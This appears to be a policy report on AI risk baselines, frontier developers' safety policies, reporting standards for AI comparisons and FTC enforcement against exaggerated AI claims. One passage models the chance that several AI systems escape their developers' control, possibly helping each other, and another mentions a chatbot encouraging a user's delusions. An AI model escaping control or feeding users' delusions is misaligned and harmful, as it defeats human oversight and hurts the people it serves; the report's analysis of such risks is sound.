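Trials are too slow to settle this for every model. New models came out during Active Site's eight-week trial, and the results appeared six months after it finished. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials about every six months to check whether quicker tests are still a good guide. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

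### From uplift to risk

The expected harm from misuse depends on how many people try, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. An uplift trial measures only part of the second factor, so its result is not a measure of overall risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of Active Site's trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because laboratory work is only one of the obstacles and outbreaks can have other human causes.

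A model's marginal risk can be small even when the absolute risk is large. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1% in a world without modern AI, 3% with today's models and 3.2% after a new release. The release's marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points on a post-AI baseline and 2.2 on a pre-AI one, while the absolute risk is 3.2%. Williams and colleagues at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, note that absolute risk is harder to estimate because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them. This difficulty is a good reason for companies to measure marginal risk, but it doesn't make a 3.2% risk acceptable.

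### What developers' policies say

The leading AI companies publish policies that describe when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes these policies for using marginal risk inconsistently and having no shared baseline.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes a threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a few world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without that fixed baseline, a new model could be compared with last year's Claude and might never cross the threshold, however dangerous it was. The best models of 2023 included GPT-4, though, so a control group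 with only the internet has slightly less help than this baseline allows.

The policy's threshold for known weapons gives no reference year. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had the abilities described in the known-weapons threshold but fell short of the threshold for new weapons, "with some uncertainty". In an outside review, MCNAIR encouraged Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants.

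Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk other developers' models already pose. Normally the chief executive and one other officer approve the company's risk reports. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

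Williams and colleagues collected the wording of five other companies' policies in October 2025. Anthropic has issued five new versions of its own policy since then, so those policies may have changed too.

| Company (date of policy) | What it compares its model with | What the comparison can affect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Another developer's highly capable model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's own safeguards, which it may lower on certain conditions |
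| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Public models with similar abilities and weaker security | How securely it recommends storing the model |
| Meta (February 2025) | A world without "this particular model" | Whether the model counts as a critical risk |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | "Currently available tools and information", including models anyone can download | Its overall assessment of the risk |
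| Amazon (February 2025) | "Other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search" | Whether the model crosses a danger threshold |

OpenAI's conditions are the most detailed. The company has to confirm rigorously that the other developer has released such a model, judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It also has to stay more protective than the other developer.

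Amazon's phrase "existing tools" could include rival models, but Gupta and colleagues used only a search engine as the baseline, which is the more cautious reading. Microsoft's wording explicitly includes downloadable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's assessment "contingent on other companies' risk tolerance".

### The case for comparing with competitors

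There is a serious argument for these clauses, even though they can look like excuses. Suppose anyone can download a model that gives real help with a weapon. If a second company puts strict safeguards on an equally capable model, a determined attacker will use the first one. Those safeguards then prevent very little harm, but they still cost money and get in the way of honest users. Anthropic admits that its filters for Claude Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests.

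Safeguards that a company adopts alone might make the world less safe. Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did, but it dropped that promise in 2026. In its view, if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will determine how fast AI advances, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to plan for.

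Biologists sometimes reason in the same way, arguing that one more laboratory working with a virus adds fairly little risk if many already do. Williams and colleagues accept the comparison but point out that biology laboratories, unlike AI companies, are strictly regulated. They also find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The airline case differs, however, because an airline's safety measures protect its passengers whatever its competitors do, while a strict AI company can't protect anyone from an attacker who uses another company's model.

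### Whether the total risk would stay the same

The case for these clauses depends on the total risk staying about the same when a company lowers its safeguards. To judge this, the company must know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. Developers struggle to assess these things even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards before determining whether the model needed them. Rivals may keep some of their safeguards secret or exaggerate what their models can do, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to believe whatever would justify lowering its own safeguards. This is less of a problem with downloadable models, because anyone can test them.

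The total risk must also not depend on how many people use a dangerous model. For accidents, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions, it clearly does. Deliberate misuse is different only if attackers know which model is the most dangerous and can easily switch to it. Suppose that 100 people want to misuse AI (all figures are invented). Thirty of them use a rival's unguarded model and succeed 40% of the time. The other 70 use a better-known company's model, whose safeguards are strong enough that they do no better than with the internet, and succeed 20% of the time. The number who succeed is

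30 × 0.4 + 70 × 0.2 = 26

If the better-known company removes its safeguards, each of the 100 has a 40% chance of success, and the expected number of successes rises to 40. The company would increase successful misuse by more than half without releasing anything more capable than its rival's model.

Finally, attackers must gain nothing from using several models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because one model may be good at what another does badly or refuses to do. The risk of losing control of AI systems can add up as well. If each of ten models had an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one would escape is

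1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

It could be higher if models that escaped helped each other.

The argument therefore seems sound only when well-informed people want to misuse an ability that a freely downloadable model already has in full. It is a poor reason to relax protections against accidents or loss of control. The policies Williams and colleagues collected mostly don't explain how a company would tell these cases apart.

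### Fixed and moving baselines

Even if every company estimated its marginal risk correctly, the total risk could still become unacceptable. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies belong, described the dilemma of choosing between a fixed and a moving baseline. A fixed baseline, such as the world of 2023, gives everyone a consistent standard. But a company that keeps to it could fall behind less careful rivals, and it ignores changes in threats unrelated to AI. A moving baseline accounts for those changes, but it also permits "risk creep", which is baseline creep across an industry. A single irresponsible release can also shift the baseline for everyone.

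*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) similarly objects that comparing new models with earlier AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Williams and colleagues illustrate the problem with a worker exposed to asbestos at five companies' mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill even without the exposure at its mine. Some courts would hold every company liable anyway. By the logic of Meta's test, which is whether the harm would have happened without one particular model, none of them would be liable.

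The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as those now common in the industry, and share enough information for others to check. This would discourage any one company from having the weakest standards. But if the baseline is updated each year to match current practice, the commitment will weaken whenever standards across the industry do.

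Anthropic has made stronger commitments for future models capable enough to automate AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections. But if even one serious competitor is careless, neither commitment applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this leaves the decision to its own judgement in the situation that worries it most.

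*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers name the baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A company can easily name its baseline, but it can't reduce the combined risk by itself. Anthropic concludes in its policy that the best solution is probably for outside bodies to oversee all the leading developers.

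A regulator with that power should use a pre-AI baseline, even in the narrow case above, where a post-AI baseline can be reasonable for a single company. A company deciding whether to release one model has to take its rivals' models as given, but a government can set rules for all models at once, including those already on sale. It therefore needs to know the total danger those models have added, which a pre-AI baseline shows.

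## What should a claim of "safer" or "better" have to state?

Researchers have written several standards for reporting AI studies, five of which are relevant to comparators: CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI in medicine, Wei and colleagues' checklist for human baselines, STREAM for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and RAVE for self-driving cars. These standards apply to papers and technical reports, while advertising law covers press releases and sales pages, where a buyer may first see a claim.

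### What the standards require

The medical standards deal mainly with the AI. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, the paper that introduced CONSORT-AI in 2020, adds 14 items to the general standard for randomised trials. Trial reports should describe the instructions and skills that users need, the setting, and how the trial handled the AI's inputs and outputs. The requirements for describing the control group still come mostly from the general standard. DECIDE-AI covers earlier studies, in which any comparison with standard care is still provisional.

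Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines, found widespread faults, and wrote the checklist that addresses them most directly. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which draws on their work, they advise researchers to calculate in advance how many people they need, avoid recruiting a biased sample, and give participants enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard.

STREAM has 28 criteria, and a developer can score one point, half a point or nothing on each. For full credit on a human baseline, a developer must report who the participants were and how it recruited them; their scores, with a measure of uncertainty; their time, tools and incentives; and any differences between their test and the AI's. All of this must be in the developer's own report, even if an earlier paper gives it. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another reference point, such as a stronger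 model's score or a threshold chosen by a panel of experts. STREAM warns that comparing models with other models can lead to "ratcheting", its term for baseline creep.

In *RAVE Checklist*, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) make 15 recommendations for comparing the crash records of self-driving cars with a benchmark. Their advice on research questions would improve most claims about AI. They think asking whether a self-driving system is safer than human drivers is too broad, because the question doesn't specify the outcome or the drivers. They would instead ask whether a particular driverless system has fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same area.

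They also recommend giving crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, which Tesla uses for Autopilot. Suppose that car A drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and car B drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Each beats its benchmark by 250,000 miles per crash, but car A has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and car B has 50% fewer.

Another rule is to count the same thing on both sides. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles. A self-driving car company counts every crash that any of its cars is in, so the human figure has to count vehicles too. In US data, the rate per vehicle is 1.8 times the rate per crash, so using the rate per crash understates the human rate by about 44% and makes the self-driving car look worse than it is.

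RAVE labels each item "required" or "recommended", but even a required item applies only where it is relevant or the data allow it. RAVE only recommends specifying which self-driving system the study evaluated and adjusting for differences in where and how people drive. That adjustment should be required, because dividing crashes by miles isn't enough to make a comparison valid, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues.

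The standards broadly agree that readers should be able to tell what researchers tested, under what conditions, and how uncertain the result is. But none of the five seems to require a comparison with the strongest realistic alternative, or a date after which authors must recheck the claim. They also do little to make authors show that the comparator suits the reader's decision. STREAM acknowledges that a report can meet its standard even if the evaluation is badly flawed, because the standard covers only the quality of reporting. For example, a developer could fully document a comparison between its AI and a small group of people who were likely to perform poorly.

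Gringras and Salahshoor point out that the medical guidelines also don't cover the most common kind of test, in which researchers try an off-the-shelf language model on a practical task without a randomised trial. They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, that covers the model and the settings researchers used.

### How well authors comply

Randomised trials of AI interventions seem to be reported fairly well. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* reviewed 65 trials and found that the median trial reported 90% of what CONSORT-AI requires, although only 10 mentioned using it. Only 3 of the 52 journals that published the trials explicitly endorsed or required CONSORT-AI.

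The missing 10% matters more than its size suggests because it often included the algorithm's version and any reference to a study protocol. Without a protocol, nobody outside the study can check whether the researchers chose the comparator and the main outcome before seeing the results.

Reporting is worse outside trials. Many recent language models can reason at length before answering, and users can often turn this reasoning on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of papers testing such models reported which setting was used.

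In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues refer to nearly 20 driving-safety comparisons from the past decade. They complain that researchers often compared cars that drive in a few places with national averages, and that some confused counts of crashes with counts of vehicles. All five work for Waymo, which benefits when others correct errors that make its cars look worse, but the errors are real. RAVE helped prompt work on an international standard, which had begun by December 2025.

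### What advertising law requires

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive advertising. In 2024 it alleged that DoNotPay, a company that sold a chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and hadn't hired lawyers to check its work. In January 2025 the FTC finalised a settlement in which DoNotPay paid $193,000 without admitting or denying the allegations.

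The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars DoNotPay from making claims about its products' "relative or absolute performance" without reliable evidence. The ban includes implied claims, so DoNotPay can't escape it by leaving the comparator vague. Calling a product a "robot lawyer" implies a comparison with lawyers. The company must have the evidence when it makes the claim. The evidence has to come from qualified people using methods that their profession accepts, and it has to be sufficient given what else is known. DoNotPay must also keep any tests or complaints that cast doubt on a claim until five years after it last uses the claim.

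The order binds only DoNotPay, but the FTC has imposed similar terms on other companies. Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising*, the detector's accuracy fell to about 53% outside academic writing, a rate the FTC described as no better than a coin toss. The FTC approved the final order against Workado in August 2025. Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners, settled in November 2024 over claims about detection, false alarms, speed and labour costs. Everything-PR, a trade site, concludes that a company comparing its product with a metal detector needs evidence for that specific comparison.

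DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts a May 2026 case as the FTC's thirteenth over exaggerated AI claims since 2024. Seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses, so companies can't assume that the FTC will ignore exaggerated claims made to business customers. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the agency has cut back enforcement over AI products' capabilities but still pursues companies that lie about them.

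The FTC's orders against DoNotPay and Workado don't settle whether a true comparison is misleading when the comparator is unrealistically weak. The FTC has mostly accused companies of having little or no evidence. A company that had carefully tested its AI against doctors without reference books would be in a much stronger position than DoNotPay, even if all its customers' doctors had the books. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) noted that the standard of evidence for claims about AI performance was still developing.

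### A protocol for comparative claims

The protocol below has eight items. The middle column separates what existing standards require from what is inferred from the evidence on trials, surgery, driving and software. The last column applies each item to an invented press-release claim about an AI that reads scans: "Our AI makes 40% fewer errors than doctors."

| Item | Basis | What a hospital can't tell from the press release |
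|---|---|---|
| Name the decision | Inferred, though RAVE requires a specific research question | Should it replace its doctors or give them the AI? |
| Justify the comparator before seeing results | Inferred, though STREAM covers advance registration of how developers will interpret results | Did the company try other comparisons first? |
| Include the strongest realistic alternative | Inferred for AI; the Declaration of Helsinki has a similar rule for patients | Do doctors with their usual software do better? |
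| Match tools, time and cases | STREAM requires disclosure and RAVE requires matching units; equal conditions are inferred | Did the doctors have references, and how long did they get? |
| Record versions and user experience | STREAM covers versions and CONSORT-AI covers skills; tracking practice over time is inferred | Is this the version on sale? |
| Give absolute rates with uncertainty | RAVE and STREAM | Did errors fall from 10 in 100 or from 10 in 10,000? |
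| Test a second comparator | Inferred, though RAVE recommends varying the analysis | Would the 40% hold against other doctors? |
| Set a date or event for rechecking | Inferred | Will the claim still be true after the next update? |

Choosing the comparator in advance matters because a company with plenty of data can keep looking until it finds a flattering result. Suppose that an AI is exactly as good as people on 20 unrelated measures. With the usual 5% threshold, the chance that it will look significantly better on at least one is

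1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

In their paper on scientific consensus, Scanlon and colleagues recommend publishing benchmarks before a company's cars have driven many miles, along with the outcomes, the data sources and an estimate of when there will be enough data. A benchmark may have to change later. After one company expanded its service in San Francisco, its cars drove more in dense areas, and the estimated human crash rate for the same driving was more than 30% above the county's average. It therefore seems better to commit to a method for calculating the benchmark than to a specific number.

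A "realistic" alternative is one the buyer could actually have. For a remote clinic, that rules out a team of specialists. The second comparator should differ from the main one in a way that could change the decision. For example, Goodall adjusted average crash rates to estimate how often sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash. Scanlon and colleagues treat such a benchmark as secondary to a comparison with the drivers now on the road, which is reasonable if the question is whether self-driving cars reduce injuries today.

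A company that rechecks its claim has to decide which period the results should cover. Results for a single version are the most relevant to a buyer, but the company may replace that version before it has enough data. Results for all versions are more precise but become less sensitive to recent changes. A rolling window, such as the latest 50 million miles, is a compromise. The company should choose the period before the analysis. Waymo (2025) calls its published crash comparison a "living dataset" and keeps old versions of the comparison online with notes on what changed. This is a good model for other companies, though updating a claim regularly is different from saying in advance what would make the company withdraw it.

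### The press release, rewritten

Suppose that the company behind the press release makes the new AI from the invented hospital example. It has tested the AI on 2,000 scans, and clinicians have read the same scans with and without their usual software. The 40% is correct, but only against clinicians without software. A claim that follows the protocol could read:

> In October 2026 we tested version 3.2 of our AI on 2,000 scans from four hospitals. Working alone, it misread 6 in 100. Clinicians misread 10 in 100 without software and 5 in 100 with the software they normally use. The AI made 4 fewer errors per 100 than clinicians without software (95% confidence interval: 2.3 to 5.7 fewer). We could not show that it was better or worse than clinicians with software (0.4 fewer to 2.4 more). We chose both comparisons before the test because some hospitals have this software and others don't. All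 the clinicians had used it for at least a year, and nobody had a time limit. Our results support using the AI only where clinicians lack such software. We will repeat the test by October 2027, or sooner if we change the AI or hospitals get better software.

The confidence intervals treat every reading as independent. Real intervals would have to account for each clinician reading many scans and for everyone reading the same scans. The claim also doesn't separate missed diseases from false alarms.

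Companies won't print all of this in an advertisement, but the most important part fits in one line: "6 errors per 100 scans, against 10 for clinicians without software and 5 for clinicians with it." The advertisement can link to a page with the rest. Companies presumably prefer the original claim, "40% fewer errors than doctors", because it is more impressive.

### What a small developer could leave out

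A better comparator usually makes a study more expensive because the study has to detect a smaller difference. In the invented example, a study needs about 720 scans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 10 errors per 100 to 6. It needs about 6,700 for the same chance of detecting the drop from 5 to 4 when clinicians add the AI to their usual software. That second result is the most relevant to a hospital that already has the software. A company with a limited budget therefore has a financial reason, as well as a marketing one, to choose the weaker comparator.

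Experts are expensive too. STREAM illustrates good reporting with an invented example in which 15 specialists get $200 an hour for a test of up to eight hours, which comes to as much as $24,000 before bonuses. Specialists who spend a day on a test can't spend it with patients, and a long study delays a product that might help people.

Several items take almost no effort, however. A developer of any size can name the decision, the comparator, the version and the test date, give the number of errors and cases, and write down its choice of comparator before the test. STREAM reports that a few sentences were enough to satisfy many of its criteria.

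If a small developer has to drop something, the second comparator is probably the best choice. Dropping it removes a check on whether the result depends on one group of people, so the developer should limit its claim to people like those it tested. The developer could also skip the long follow-up, but then it could describe only users' early outcomes.

Human participants are harder to do without. A developer could reuse scores that other researchers have published, but these would have all the weaknesses of an external control. STREAM allows developers of less advanced models to compare them with a stronger model instead of with people. That can be enough to show that a model isn't unusually dangerous, but it can't support a claim about how the model compares with doctors.

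After an update, the developer can recheck the AI without repeating the whole study. It can run the new version on the saved scans and keep the clinicians' results until their tools or training change. To avoid tuning the AI to those scans, the developer needs to add new ones from time to time, with new clinician readings.

A developer that wants to claim its AI should replace current practice most needs to state how the AI compares with the strongest realistic alternative. If it can't pay for that comparison alone, it could share the work with a customer. For example, a hospital that already records its own errors could run the AI on its scans without showing clinicians the results, and both sides would learn how the AI compares with the hospital's current staff and software. If no customer agrees, the developer can still report how its AI compared with clinicians working without software,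 as long as it describes them that way and not just as "doctors".
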